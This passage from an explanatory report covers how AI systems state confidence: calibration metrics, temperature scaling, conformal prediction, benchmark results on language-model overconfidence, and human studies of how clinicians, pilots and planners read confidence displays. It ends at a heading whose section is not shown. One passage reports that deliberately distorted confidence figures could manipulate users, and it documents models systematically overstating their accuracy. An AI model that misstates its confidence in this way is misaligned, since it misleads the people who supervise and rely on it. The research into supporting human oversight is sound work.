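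The split is only approximate. Uncertainty that looks like pure chance from the vital signs may disappear once a blood culture comes back. Also, if all five networks are trained on the same records and those include no pregnant women, they may agree on a wrong figure for a pregnant patient, so agreement doesn't prove that the model has learned enough about that kind of patient.

### Measuring calibration

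Let *C* be the stated confidence, and let *Z* be 1 if the recommendation is right and 0 if it is wrong. A system is perfectly calibrated if

P(*Z* = 1 | *C* = *c*) = *c*

for every figure *c* that it states. To test this, researchers sort past recommendations into bins by stated confidence and compare each bin's average confidence with the share that were right. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of recommendations in each bin:

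ECE = Σ_b (*n_b* / *N*) × |share right in bin *b* − average confidence in bin *b*|.

Here is an invented record of 200 recommendations.

| Stated confidence | Recommendations | Right | Share right | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40 | 26 | 65% | −5 points |
| 75% | 60 | 42 | 70% | 5 points |
| 90% | 100 | 72 | 72% | 18 points |

The ECE is 0.2 × 5 + 0.3 × 5 + 0.5 × 18 = 11.5 points. Most of it comes from the bottom row, where the system stated 90% confidence in 100 recommendations but only 72 were right. Supervisors cannot be expected to spot such a gap unaided. In *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024), people worked with an AI that stated 80% confidence on average but was right 70% of the time. Only 26% of them recognised it as overconfident.

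The result depends somewhat on the choice of bins, because overstatements and understatements within a bin cancel out. A low ECE also does not mean the figures are useful. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, describe an extreme case, a system that always states its overall accuracy. In the example, it would attach 70% to all 200 recommendations. Its ECE would be zero, but the supervisor could not tell which recommendations to doubt.

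The missing quality is discrimination, the tendency of right recommendations to have higher figures than wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right recommendation has a higher figure than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. The record in the table has an AUROC of 0.53, and chance would give 0.5. The Brier score, the average of (*C* − *Z*)², reflects both calibration and discrimination, and lower scores are better. A forecaster gets the best expected Brier score by reporting the probability she actually believes.

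### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling corrects overconfidence by dividing every raw score by the same number, *T*, before applying softmax. A *T* above 1 spreads probability more evenly across the possible answers. The developer tests values of *T* on cases that were not in the training data and chooses the one that gives the known correct answers the highest probability overall.

| Diagnosis | Raw score | Probability | Probability with *T* = 2 |
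|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 4 | 84.4% | 62.9% |
| Heart failure | 2 | 11.4% | 23.1% |
| Blood clot in the lung | 1 | 4.2% | 14.0% |

The order of the options stays the same, so the system still recommends pneumonia and is right as often as before. *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (2026) tested two openly available language models that were strongly overconfident on medical exam questions, and a single temperature removed most of the calibration error.

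A single value of *T* cannot fix every kind of error. If the 200 recommendations above were choices between two options, a *T* of about 2.3 would correct the 90% figures to 72%. But it would also lower the 75% figures to 62%, although 70% of those recommendations were right, and the 60% figures to 54%, although 65% were right. Isotonic regression is more flexible because it maps stated confidence to observed frequency with a step function that never decreases. It would replace 60%, 75% and 90% with 65%, 70% and 72%. Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025), in *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, used it on a network that predicted rain in Australia, and the ECE fell from 8.9 points to 0.8.

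In the invented record, recalibration would make the confidence figures accurate but leave the AUROC at 0.53. The corrected figures would show the supervisor that the system can barely distinguish its wrong recommendations from its right ones.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces the single recommendation with a set of options and guarantees how often the set contains the right one. The developer needs *n* calibration cases with known answers and chooses an error allowance, α. With 99 cases and an allowance of 10%, the basic version works as follows.

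1. For each calibration case, take the probability the model gave to the correct option and subtract it from 1. The result is the case's score, and a high score means the model did badly.
2. Sort the scores and find the one at position (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Here that is 100 × 0.9 = 90, so the cutoff is the 90th smallest score.
3. For a new case, calculate the same score for every option, and show the options whose score is no higher than the cutoff.

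If the cutoff is 0.80, the screen shows every option with a probability of at least 20%. For the patient in the last column of the temperature table, those options are pneumonia and heart failure.

If the new case comes from the same source as the 99 old ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined order. It therefore has a 90% chance of falling in the lowest 90 places, and whenever it does, the right option is in the set. This guarantee holds even if the model is poor or badly calibrated.

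The 90% is an average over cases. If 100 of 1,000 patients have an unusual form of the disease, and the set contains the right diagnosis for 95% of the ordinary patients and 45% of the unusual ones, the overall rate is 90%. A physician who relies on that figure for an unusual patient will greatly overestimate the chance that the set contains the right diagnosis. The 90% is also an average over possible calibration samples. With only 99 calibration cases, the true rate for one hospital's cutoff can easily be three percentage points higher or lower.

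The guarantee also fails, and the rate could be anything, when new cases differ systematically from the old ones, as they do after a hospital buys a new scanner or starts admitting sicker patients.

Coverage doesn't measure the size of the set. A set that lists every possible diagnosis always contains the right one but is no help. The medical exam study found that conformal prediction met its guarantee in every setting, but the sets were informative only when the underlying model was accurate.

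### Subgroups, rare events and new conditions

Percentages that are right on average can mislead in the same way. *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026) tested a language model on diagnostic cases. In most conditions, the model was always right and stated a confidence of 75% to 85%. But when signs of Alzheimer's disease competed with signs of depression, it was right in only 44.4% of trials, with an average confidence of 72.8%. That condition had just nine trials, so the size of the gap is uncertain. On an overall score, the model would have looked slightly too cautious, even though it was overconfident in the kind of ambiguous case where a physician most needs a warning.

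One remedy is multicalibration, which requires the figures to be calibrated within each group on a chosen list as well as overall. It protects only those groups, and each needs enough past cases for the developer to compare the figures with how often the recommendations were right.

Calibration is less informative and harder to check when the event is rare. If one patient in 100 develops sepsis, a program that predicts "no sepsis" for everyone with 99% confidence is perfectly calibrated and misses every case. A program that does pick out some patients will state high risks so seldom that they are hard to verify. If it gives ten patients an 80% risk and six develop sepsis, the 80% may still be right, because an accurate 80% would produce six or fewer cases about 12% of the time. Errors in these rare high risks also have little effect on ECE, since overstating the risk by 50 points in 1% of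 cases adds only half a point.

New conditions can make a good figure wrong without any change to the program. Imagine a model calibrated at a specialist clinic where half the patients have a certain disease. A figure of 90% there means odds of 9 to 1. A screening programme then adopts the model for a population in which one person in ten has the disease. The odds before any test drop from 1 to 1 down to 1 to 9, so the same findings now imply odds of 1 to 1. The screen still shows 90%, but the true probability is 50%. (This assumes that the disease looks the same in both places.)

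### How well language models state their confidence

Michael and colleagues gave 11 language models, mostly from 2024 and 2025, six sets of questions. On average, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time, but the gap depended heavily on difficulty. In one set, the models guessed the age at which a person would die and stated how likely the guess was to be within a given number of years of the actual age. Their confidence rose as the range widened, but by less than it should have. For the narrowest range, they stated 34.2% when the true probability, taken from US life tables, was 9.6%. For the widest, they stated 80.5% when it was 92.0%.

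Newer models vary widely in how reliable their stated confidence is. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 four-option questions, some of them practically unanswerable, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. Someone who guesses at random and always states 25% confidence has an expected Brier score of 0.1875, where lower is better. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer with internet access. Five models did worse than the random guesser, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of the newer models, came last at 0.367.

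Models that state the same confidence can also differ in accuracy. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, asked several models to read values from charts. GPT-5.6 Sol stated an average confidence of 97.9% and was right 97.1% of the time, while Gemini 3.1 Pro stated 97.8% and was right 84.3% of the time. Although the quiz had only 34 underlying questions, each in three variants, a hospital that switches models cannot assume that answers given with 98% confidence will be as accurate as before.

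*Jev in Medicine* (2026) compared GPT-6 Sol with a system called Jev on medical questions. GPT-6 Sol overstated its accuracy by 8.4 to 16.0 points, depending on the test, and Jev by 5.8 to 13.6. When GPT-6 Sol gave a probability between 80% and 90%, it was right only 41.1% of the time. Jev made more errors, 346 against 237, but gave a probability of 90% or more for only 48 of them, compared with 180 of GPT-6 Sol's. A physician who double-checked only answers below 90% would therefore miss far more of GPT-6 Sol's errors, even though it was the more accurate system.

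The worst results come from Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), a test of 2,500 very hard academic questions. In August 2025, the most accurate model listed answered 25.3% correctly and had a calibration error of 50 points, on a measure that gives large gaps more weight than ECE does. According to an encyclopedia article on the test, the best accuracy had risen to 45.9% by February 2026, but the calibration error was still 50 points. These figures exaggerate the problem for everyday use, because the test includes only questions that several leading models had already answered incorrectly. But they fit Michael and colleagues' finding that overconfidence is greatest on the hardest questions.

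Stated confidence may be wrong partly because of how models turn internal information into a number. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models have a well-calibrated internal signal of their accuracy, but this signal is almost unrelated to the one behind the confidence they state. In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) found small groups of components that inflate the stated figure in two models, and adjusting them improved calibration considerably. Both methods need access to the model's internals, which a hospital renting a commercial model does not have.

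Training a model for calibration helps less than the drop in its expected calibration error (ECE) suggests. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, with a reward for accurate confidence. Its ECE fell, but its AUROC, which measures how well confidence separates correct answers from incorrect ones, did not improve because the model only shifted its stated confidence among a few high values. Between an easier mathematics test and a harder one, accuracy fell by 39.1% but average confidence fell by only 9.7%.

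### Matching the supervisor's own confidence

Even perfect calibration may not lead to the best decisions if the supervisor has information of her own. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, prove this for choices between two actions. They assume, for example, that if a rational person would treat a patient at some level of her own confidence and the AI's, she would also treat if either were higher.

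The invented example below shows how this can go wrong. The AI gives the probability that a patient will benefit from a treatment. The physician has already formed an opinion and is either doubtful or fairly sure. The cells show how many patients would benefit.

| AI's confidence | Physician doubtful | Physician fairly sure | All patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 30 of 50 (60%) | 30 of 50 (60%) | 60 of 100 |
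| 80% | 8 of 20 (40%) | 72 of 80 (90%) | 80 of 100 |

The last column shows that the AI is perfectly calibrated. The physician's confidence is also informative: 78% of the patients she is fairly sure about would benefit, compared with 54% of the others. If treating without benefit is as bad as withholding a useful treatment, she should treat whenever the chance of benefit is above 50%. She would then treat a patient she is doubtful about when the AI gives 60% but not when it gives 80%. No consistent person would do this, so the best she can do consistently is to treat everyone, which gives 140 right decisions out of 200 instead of 144.

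This pattern could arise if the 80% figures relied on a blood test that a certain drug distorts. The physician is doubtful about those 20 patients because she knows they take the drug, and the AI lacks that information. The patients at 60% had no blood test, and her doubts about them are only general caution.

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez call the missing property human-alignment. If *h* is the person's confidence in an outcome and *b* the AI's, perfect alignment means that the outcome is never less likely when both figures are higher:

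P(*Y* = 1 | *h*, *b*) ≤ P(*Y* = 1 | *h′*, *b′*) whenever *h* ≤ *h′* and *b* ≤ *b′*.

With perfect alignment, there is always an optimal way of deciding that is consistent. Multicalibration achieves approximate alignment if the groups are the levels of the person's own confidence. In the example, a doubtful physician would see 40% instead of 80%, and a fairly sure one would see 90%. The system would have to ask for the physician's confidence before showing its own.

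The theorem reduces the physician's judgement to a single number, which is its main weakness as a description of practice. If the screen also showed that the 80% came from the blood test, a physician who knew about the drug would have a good reason to discount the figure. But this works only if the rationale is faithful and the physician has time to read it.

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025), in *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*, tested the idea with 703 people in a card game. Players saw 21 cards from a pile of 65, guessed the colour of a card drawn from the pile, and could revise the guess after seeing the AI's confidence. The researchers made the AI perfectly calibrated and varied alignment by biasing which cards the players saw. When their first choice was wrong, players in the better-aligned groups ended with the best choice at least 15 percentage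 points more often.

The bias also changed what the players knew, so alignment may not explain the whole difference. A cleaner comparison kept the bias the same and used multicalibration to change only the AI's confidence figures. This change improved the players' choices by about two points, but the evidence of improvement was weak for players who had started with the wrong choice.

Alignment may also make a system easier to learn. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2026) compares how fast losses from mistakes can grow as a person gains experience. Without alignment, she may have to learn what to do for every combination of her own confidence and the AI's. With perfect alignment, she needs only one threshold on the AI's confidence for each level of her own. For example, when she is doubtful, she might treat only if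 the AI states more than 70%.

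## How confidence is displayed and how people respond

A rule such as "treat if the AI's estimate is above 70%" works only if the physician interprets the 70% correctly. An interface can show the same estimate as a number, a word, a shaded band or a list of diagnoses, and physicians can misread each form in different ways.

### Seven formats

| Format | Example | What the reader has to do | How she can misread it |
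|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage | "Pneumonia, 70%" | Weigh the figure against her own evidence and the cost of each mistake | Assumes that someone has checked the figure |
| Category | "Somewhat confident" | Know what range the label covers | Treats the lower label as "wrong" |
| Frequency | "Right in 7 of 10 cases like this" | Know which cases count as similar | Assumes they resemble hers in every way that matters |
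| Interval | "8 nurses needed, probably 6 to 11" | Look at the width of the range | Looks at how high the range reaches |
| Set of answers | "Pneumonia or heart failure" | Know how often such sets contain the right answer | Treats the listed options as equally likely and the others as impossible |
| Hedged wording | "This is probably pneumonia" | Turn the word into a rough probability | Picks a different probability from the one intended |
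| Graded alarm | "OK", "potentially too high", "too high" | Decide which grades deserve a check | Ignores the middle grade |

A percentage is especially useful when one mistake is worse than the other. Nizri and colleagues give the example of a couple planning an outdoor wedding, who will probably move it indoors if there is a 30% chance of rain. A forecast of "no rain" would not help them. However, a percentage can describe either the chance of an event or the confidence in a recommendation. A program that estimates a 30% risk of sepsis is 70% confident in its recommendation not to treat, so a screen that puts "70%" next to "sepsis" could easily mislead a nurse.

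Some systems give a likelihood ratio, which takes more work to read. Suppose an aid judges whether a picture contains more blue or more orange dots, and reports a ratio of 39 to 1 for blue. The evidence is 39 times as likely if the picture is mostly blue as if it is mostly orange. If the two kinds of picture are equally common, the probability of blue is 97.5%. If only one picture in ten is mostly blue, the probability is about 81%. Tatasciore and colleagues describe experiments by Bartlett and McCarley in which people did this task with an aid that stated its certainty as a numerical rating, a likelihood ratio or a percentage. None of the three formats improved people's use of the aid.

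Frequencies have done better in at least one medical task. Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues (2026), in *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, summarise a 2024 study of skin-cancer screening by Cao, Liu and Huang. People who saw the model's uncertainty as a frequency adjusted their reliance more appropriately and were less affected by confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. The quality of the joint decisions also varied with people's age and their familiarity with statistics. However, "7 of 10 cases like this" can sound like a record of past cases. If the 70% came straight from a softmax formula, nobody has counted those cases, and the wording makes the figure seem better supported than it is.

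Hedged wording is the least precise format because one reader may take "probably" to mean 60% and another 90%. A designer can define a phrase in advance, as Tatasciore and colleagues did for "somewhat confident", but the hedges in a language model's free text have no such definitions.

### Pilots and the icing aid

Ice on an aircraft can make it stall, and the pilot has little time to respond. In *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*, 27 pilots flew 20 simulated approaches involving ice. Nine had no aid, nine had a status display that described the problem, and nine had a command display that gave instructions. Both aids helped when their information was accurate. When it was inaccurate, pilots with an aid did worse than those without one, especially if they had the command display. Pilots who knew when to doubt the aid could have kept the benefit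 and avoided some of the harm.

In *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, McGuirl and Sarter (2006) tested whether a confidence display could help people judge when to trust a decision aid. Thirty instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator with a neural-network aid that helped them detect and handle icing. Half knew only how reliable the aid was overall. The other half also saw a continuously updated graph of its confidence.

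The pilots who saw the aid's updated confidence had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice. They were more likely to reverse their first response when it wasn't working, and they estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely. According to Tatasciore and colleagues, they were also less prone to automation bias, the tendency to follow a computer's advice without checking it against other information. But they commonly rejected all low-confidence advice, including advice that was right.

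Always rejecting low-confidence advice is a worse strategy than it sounds. If there are only two possible responses and the confidence figures are well calibrated, the system's confidence in its recommendation cannot fall below 50%, because it would then recommend the other response. Suppose "low" means 60%. A pilot who always rejects such advice will be right 40% of the time, compared with 60% for one who always accepts it. Low confidence is a reason to check the instruments, and to reject the advice only if they support the other response. With three or more possible responses, a recommendation can be more likely wrong than right and still be the best available.

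The students who worked with "somewhat" and "highly" confident labels also agreed with the advice less often when it had the lower label, whether the advice was right or wrong. This changes how readily they accept advice but does not necessarily make them better at spotting errors.

Confidence displays also help more when their figures are more accurate. *Effects of Probabilistic Risk Situation Awareness Tool (RSAT)* examined a tool that showed operators the probability of hazardous weather along a flight path. With the most accurate version, the Brier score of the operators' judgements was 41% better than without the tool. With a version closer to current forecasts, it was only 7% better. The operators also remained much less well calibrated than the tool, so they were not using all the information it displayed.

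### Alarms with more than two states

A conventional alarm is either on or off. The system usually measures something continuous, such as pressure, but the alarm shows only whether the measurement has crossed a threshold. Designers set the threshold low to avoid missing real dangers, which produces many false alarms. Wiczorek and Manzey write in *Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments* that operators who lose trust in the alarms either ignore them, which is unsafe, or cross-check every one, which takes time from their other work.

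A likelihood alarm adds at least one middle state to show how likely a real problem is. If an ordinary alarm sounds 100 times and 20 of the problems are real, a likelihood alarm might divide those 100 alarms as follows.

| Grade | Alarms | Real problems | Share real |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Too high" | 25 | 15 | 60% |
| "Potentially too high" | 75 | 5 | 7% |

An operator with time for only 25 checks would find about five real problems if she picked ordinary alarms at random, and 15 if she checked those marked "too high". The grading helps her choose which alarms to check, but doesn't make the sensor any better. If she learns to treat "potentially too high" as "OK", though, she will miss the other five problems every time.

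Tatasciore and colleagues report that Wiczorek, Manzey and others found better outcomes with graded alarms than with two-state ones, presumably because operators could estimate more accurately whether an alarm was real. Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk later compared a two-state alarm with three- and four-stage versions in *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems*. More stages carry more information, but an operator under pressure may treat the two lower stages alike and the two upper stages alike, in effect using the four-stage alarm as a two-state one.

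Grading helped with alarms, but Bartlett and McCarley's certainty figures did not help with dots. One plausible reason is that an operator with several tasks can use the grade to decide whether to look at further evidence, while someone classifying dots is already looking at all the evidence. If so, a confidence display is most valuable when the supervisor has further evidence to check but cannot check all of it.

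### Sets of possible answers

Conformal prediction produces a set of possible answers that contains the right one at a guaranteed average rate. The set combines a recommendation with a sign of doubt, since a set of six diagnoses suggests a harder case than a set of one. Because the guarantee is only an average, even a set with one diagnosis may be wrong.

*Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (2024) reports a preregistered experiment, in which the researchers fixed their plan before collecting data. They measured each participant's accuracy and response time. A set could speed people up by narrowing the choice or slow them down by giving them more to think about. The researchers gave the conformal sets and a second type of set the same empirical coverage, so both contained the right answer equally often and any difference in results came from how the sets expressed uncertainty.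 According to the title, the conformal sets improved people's decisions overall.

That comparison does not settle whether a set is better than a calibrated probability. Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, argue that the value of these sets for human decisions is still unclear, because a coverage guarantee is hard to connect to a decision-maker's goals and how she uses the set. The patient in the earlier example had probabilities of 63% for pneumonia, 23% for heart failure and 14% for a blood clot in the lung, and the set listed only the first two. If those probabilities are calibrated, the set hides the fact that pneumonia is nearly three times as likely as heart failure.

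The set also leaves out the clot, which may be the most urgent of the three diagnoses. If missing a clot does 19 times as much harm as treating one that isn't there, the physician should treat whenever the probability of a clot is above 1/(1 + 19), or 5%. She can see from the three percentages that 14% is well above this, but if she is shown only the set, she may not think of a clot at all. The guarantee doesn't account for the harm of leaving out a diagnosis, because it covers only how often the set contains the correct one.

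### The nurse-scheduling study

Rollwagen and colleagues built a system to help hospital wards plan shifts, and their study shows how professionals read an interval. Ward managers usually prepare these plans four to ten weeks ahead. The system forecast how much care patients would need over the next 30 days and how many staff would be unexpectedly absent. A neural network made hourly forecasts, which the system added up into early, late and night shifts. It then converted minutes of care into the number of nurses needed, counting 480 minutes per nurse per shift.

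A separate, rule-based program suggested changes to the plan. It gave penalty points for understaffing, overstaffing and breaches of working rules, such as more than five working days in a row. It then looked for single changes that reduced the total. For example, it might give a nurse a day off when the early shift would otherwise have too many people. The planner could accept or decline each suggestion.

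Sixteen staff at one hospital took part: 12 ward managers or their assistants and four registered nurses. They wore eye-tracking glasses and thought aloud while working with a realistic plan for a ward of 22 fictitious nurses. They used three versions of the forecast screen. The first showed a simple line. The second added a lighter band around the line, showing the 95% prediction interval, a range meant to contain the actual value 95 times in 100. The third also showed how earlier forecasts had compared with what happened. The researchers drew the bands by hand to suit the questions, so the study tested how people read intervals, not whether the system's intervals were right.

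Participants were good at finding days that needed action. They averaged between 0.94 and 0.96 with all three versions, on a score from 0 to 1 that falls when someone misses a right day or adds a wrong one. They scored lower when they had to find the days with the least uncertain forecast of care demand, averaging 0.38 with the band and 0.28 with the band and past results. For the days with the most uncertain forecast of absences, they averaged 0.31 with the band and 0.50 with the band and past results.

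Many participants looked for the peak or trough of the band when they should have compared its width. One said that a particular day must be the most uncertain because the band peaked there. Others confused the band with the forecast itself. Participants could click an information button to read that a wider band meant a more uncertain forecast, but people kept making these mistakes after reading it. The past results seemed to help with the question about absences, where participants found 75% of the right days instead of 44%. But everyone saw that version last, so practice may explain the improvement.

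Those who understood the band often didn't know how to act on it. One asked, "what do I do with the uncertainty??" Another said they would plan extra staff as a buffer on days when the forecast of absences was very uncertain.

Participants also rated their confidence in their decisions from 1 to 7. The average was 5.00 with the line alone, 3.94 with the band and 4.44 with the band and past results. Only the drop from the line alone to the band was statistically significant. Lower confidence can be good when a forecast is uncertain, since a planner who sees a wide band should be less sure how many nurses she needs. But participants often misread the band, and their confidence was unrelated to how well they answered the questions, so some of the drop was probably due to confusion.

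Earlier studies found that people understood intervals without an explanation and felt more confident with them. Rollwagen and colleagues suggest that the results may differ because the users and setting were specialised. They also cite a study by Prabhudesai and colleagues in which 17 laypeople predicted house prices. Seeing the uncertainty made them reason more carefully and reduced their overreliance on the system. The nurse study is too small to overturn such results, but it shows that designers cannot assume hospital staff will read a band correctly, even with instructions on the screen.

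In the second half of the study, each participant saw six suggested changes with a short reason, such as "reduction of overstaffing", and six without. On average, they accepted 4.50 of the six with reasons and 4.44 of the six without, and their confidence was almost the same in both cases. Eleven participants called the reasons useful, while three did not notice them.

The eye tracking did show a difference when reasons were on the screen. The median share of looking time spent on the suggestions rose from 18.8% to 23.7%, and the share spent on the shift plan fell from 71.2% to 63.5%. Rollwagen and colleagues conclude that the reasons replaced checking. Participants read a reassuring phrase and paid less attention to the plan, the only place they could see whether the suggestion made sense.

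This pattern is worrying, but the evidence for it is indirect. Extra text takes time to read, so the shares would shift somewhat even if people checked the plan as carefully as before. The average time on the plan fell from 124 to 104 seconds, but the times varied so widely that the researchers do not claim a reliable change. They also counted how many suggestions people accepted but did not score whether each one was good, so the study cannot show whether anyone missed an error.

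For the forecasts, Rollwagen and colleagues recommend replacing the band with something simpler, such as colour-coded risk categories or a written warning when uncertainty passes a threshold, and adding a proposed response, such as bringing in a reserve nurse. These ideas follow sensibly from the interviews, but the researchers did not test them. Categories would also bring back the problem seen with the icing aid, where pilots treated "low confidence" as simply an instruction to reject.

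### When the displayed figure is wrong

A reader can also fully understand a format and still be misled by the number in it. Li and colleagues measured this effect by asking people whether a photograph showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco, which people working alone get right about 65% of the time. Each participant made a first choice, saw the AI's answer and its confidence as a percentage, and then made a final choice. The AI was right 70% of the time for every group, but one group saw an average confidence of 60%, another 70% and a third 80%.

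A second experiment, with 126 new participants, added a warning before ten practice photos about whether the AI was overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated. Participants found out after each practice photo whether their answer was right, and after the tenth how accurate the AI had been. Both experiments then used 30 photos without feedback. In the table, the gain is the improvement from people's first choices to their final ones.

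| Average confidence shown | Adoption of advice, no warning | Gain in accuracy, no warning | Adoption of advice, with warning | Gain in accuracy, with warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (too low) | 40.5% | 6.5 points | 44.9% | 7.0 points |
| 70% (correct) | 57.0% | 11.9 points | 58.8% | 12.5 points |
| 80% (too high) | 69.6% | 7.2 points | 46.1% | 8.0 points |

An error of ten points in the displayed confidence, in either direction, removed about 40% of the benefit of having the AI. People followed more wrong advice when the confidence was too high and rejected more correct advice when it was too low.

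The warning raised the share of people who noticed that the AI was overconfident from 26% to 74%, and the share who noticed that it was underconfident from 29% to 76%. But their decisions hardly improved. People warned about an overconfident AI followed less wrong advice than those who had no warning, but they also rejected more right advice, so the two changes roughly cancelled out. They also trusted both the AI's percentages and its answers less, although the answers were as accurate as before.

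The warning's wording may have contributed to this. It gave the example of an AI that claims 90% confidence and is right 70% of the time, a gap of 20 points, when the real gap was 10. A person who took the example literally would have corrected too far. But even an accurate warning leaves the supervisor to do the subtraction for every case. If the developer knows the size of the error, correcting the figure before displaying it is simpler. Li and colleagues also regard better calibration as the fundamental solution.

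### Adjusting the figure or the reader

Even a correct 90% may not feel like 90%. Prospect theory, an account of decisions under risk by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, holds that people give too much weight to small probabilities and too little to large ones. If *p* is the stated probability, its weight in a decision is

*w*(*p*) = *p*^γ / [*p*^γ + (1 − *p*)^γ]^(1/γ).

The number γ sets the strength of the distortion, and γ = 1 means no distortion. Nizri and colleagues used 0.71, which an earlier survey had found for people in the United States. At that value, readers give a stated 90% a weight of about 79% and a stated 10% a weight of about 17%. The researchers correct for this by inverting the formula. For readers to give an event a weight of 80%, the screen has to show about 91%.

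They tested this with 150 people who saw rain forecasts and said how likely they were to cancel an outdoor activity, and with 175 who decided on loans. Different groups saw the model's original figures, calibrated figures, or either set with the adjustment. Calibration alone barely changed how closely people's decisions followed the model. In both tasks, decisions followed the model more closely when the figures were calibrated and adjusted than when they were only calibrated. People reported similar trust in the model whichever version they saw.

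The study measured agreement with the model, so it doesn't show that people made better decisions. The adjustment also makes the displayed figures wrong on purpose. A supervisor who has learned to read percentages literally would see 91% for recommendations that are right 80% of the time, which is roughly the same error that did harm in the photo task. The formula also turns a true risk of 10% into a displayed risk of less than 5%, which would be hard to defend for sepsis.

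Nizri and colleagues cite work by Vodrahalli and colleagues in which people's final decisions were more accurate when the AI appeared more confident than it should have been. Exaggerated confidence could help when people would otherwise reject too much good advice. But it would also make wrong recommendations more convincing, and Li and colleagues warn that anyone able to adjust confidence figures could use them to manipulate users.

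Another approach is to change the supervisor's confidence in her own judgment and leave the AI's confidence figure as it is. In the nurse study, participants who were more confident in their decisions accepted fewer suggestions. Ma, Shi and colleagues (2024) argue in *Are You Really Sure?* that this effect of self-confidence is one reason displays of AI confidence have had mixed results. An overconfident person dismisses good advice whatever percentage is shown with it, and an underconfident person accepts bad advice.

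In the first experiment by Ma and colleagues, people predicted strangers' incomes and rated their own confidence before seeing the AI's recommendation. They made more errors when their confidence did not match whether they were right. The researchers then tried three ways to correct this mismatch without any AI: asking people to think of reasons they might be wrong, asking them to treat the prediction as a bet, and giving them feedback on how well their confidence matched their accuracy. Thinking of opposing reasons and getting feedback both worked, but people found thinking of opposing reasons more demanding and liked it less. In a final experiment with AI recommendations, people whose self-confidence had been corrected performed better and rejected fewer correct recommendations, but accepted wrong ones as often as before.

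## Experiments that show operators reasons, confidence or both

Most of the studies of confidence displays did not show operators the reasons for a recommendation. Tatasciore and colleagues varied reasons and confidence separately in the vehicle task, and they knew of no earlier experiment that had tested how reasons and case-by-case confidence work together. They hoped that each would make the other more useful. A low confidence label might prompt operators to check the reasons when the recommendation was most likely to be wrong, and detailed reasons should then help more than sparse ones.

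### The screen and the design

Each of the 131 students completed 200 missions. A map showed the two vehicles' routes and their figures for time, fuel and visibility, where lower was always better. Four yellow symbols marked the conditions, each with a letter for the figure it affected and a number to add or subtract. A symbol counted only if it lay on a vehicle's route. Using the map and the mission's weights, the students could work out every answer themselves. In 20 practice missions without the Recommender, they had chosen the right vehicle about 83% of the time.

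With low transparency, the Recommender added only a table with taller rows for the factors that had more weight. With high transparency, the table also labelled each vehicle "better" or "poorer" on each factor, and the Recommender's bar charts showed the amount it had added or subtracted next to each condition's symbol. A green border marked the vehicle it rated better. Every mistake showed up in these charts as a missing symbol or a wrong amount. With low transparency, a student could find a mistake only by working out the answer.

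Every student did 100 missions with each version. Sixty-seven of them also saw a confidence label with every recommendation, and the other 64 never saw one. In each block of 100 missions, the labels matched the 60% and 90% that the students had learned.

| Label | Recommendation right | Recommendation wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Somewhat confident" | 30 | 20 | 60% |
| "Highly confident" | 45 | 5 | 90% |

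After each mission, the students found out whether the Recommender had been right and whether they had.

### What the reasons changed

| | Low transparency, no labels | High transparency, no labels | Low transparency, labels | High transparency, labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 85% | 91% | 87% | 91% |
| Correct rejection rate | 72% | 73% | 72% | 73% |
| Sensitivity, *d′* | 1.79 | 2.18 | 1.83 | 2.13 |
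| Criterion, *c* | −0.23 | −0.40 | −0.27 | −0.39 |
| Time for a correct decision | 11.9 s | 10.7 s | 11.4 s | 10.7 s |
| Workload, from 1 to 10 | 4.56 | 4.31 | 4.48 | 4.17 |
| Trust, from 1 to 5 | 2.29 | 2.58 | 2.52 | 2.62 |

Detailed reasons made the students more accurate, almost entirely because they accepted more correct recommendations. Among the students without labels, high transparency led to about 4.5 more correct recommendations accepted and 0.25 more errors caught per hundred missions. Their *d′* rose because it combines both rates, and their criterion moved further towards agreement.

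The students also decided slightly faster and found the work a little easier, although the charts gave them more to look at. This fits Fok and Weld's argument that a rationale helps if checking it takes less effort than solving the task, since students who could see the Recommender's sums didn't have to do all of them themselves. They saved at most 1.3 seconds per correct decision, and the time saved was not statistically significant among the students with labels.

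Surprisingly, the correct rejection rate did not change, even though the evidence of each mistake was now on the screen. One possible reason is that refuting a recommendation took more work than confirming it. A student could see at a glance that the bars favoured Plan A, but she had to compare the bars with the map to notice a missing rain symbol. The researchers did not track the students' eyes, so they could not tell who had made that comparison.

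The students chose the right vehicle 83% of the time in practice missions without the Recommender, but only 72% or 73% of the time when the Recommender was wrong. Wrong advice may have drawn them away from answers they would have found on their own. The comparison is rough because the practice missions came first and may have been easier than the ones the Recommender got wrong.

### What the confidence labels changed

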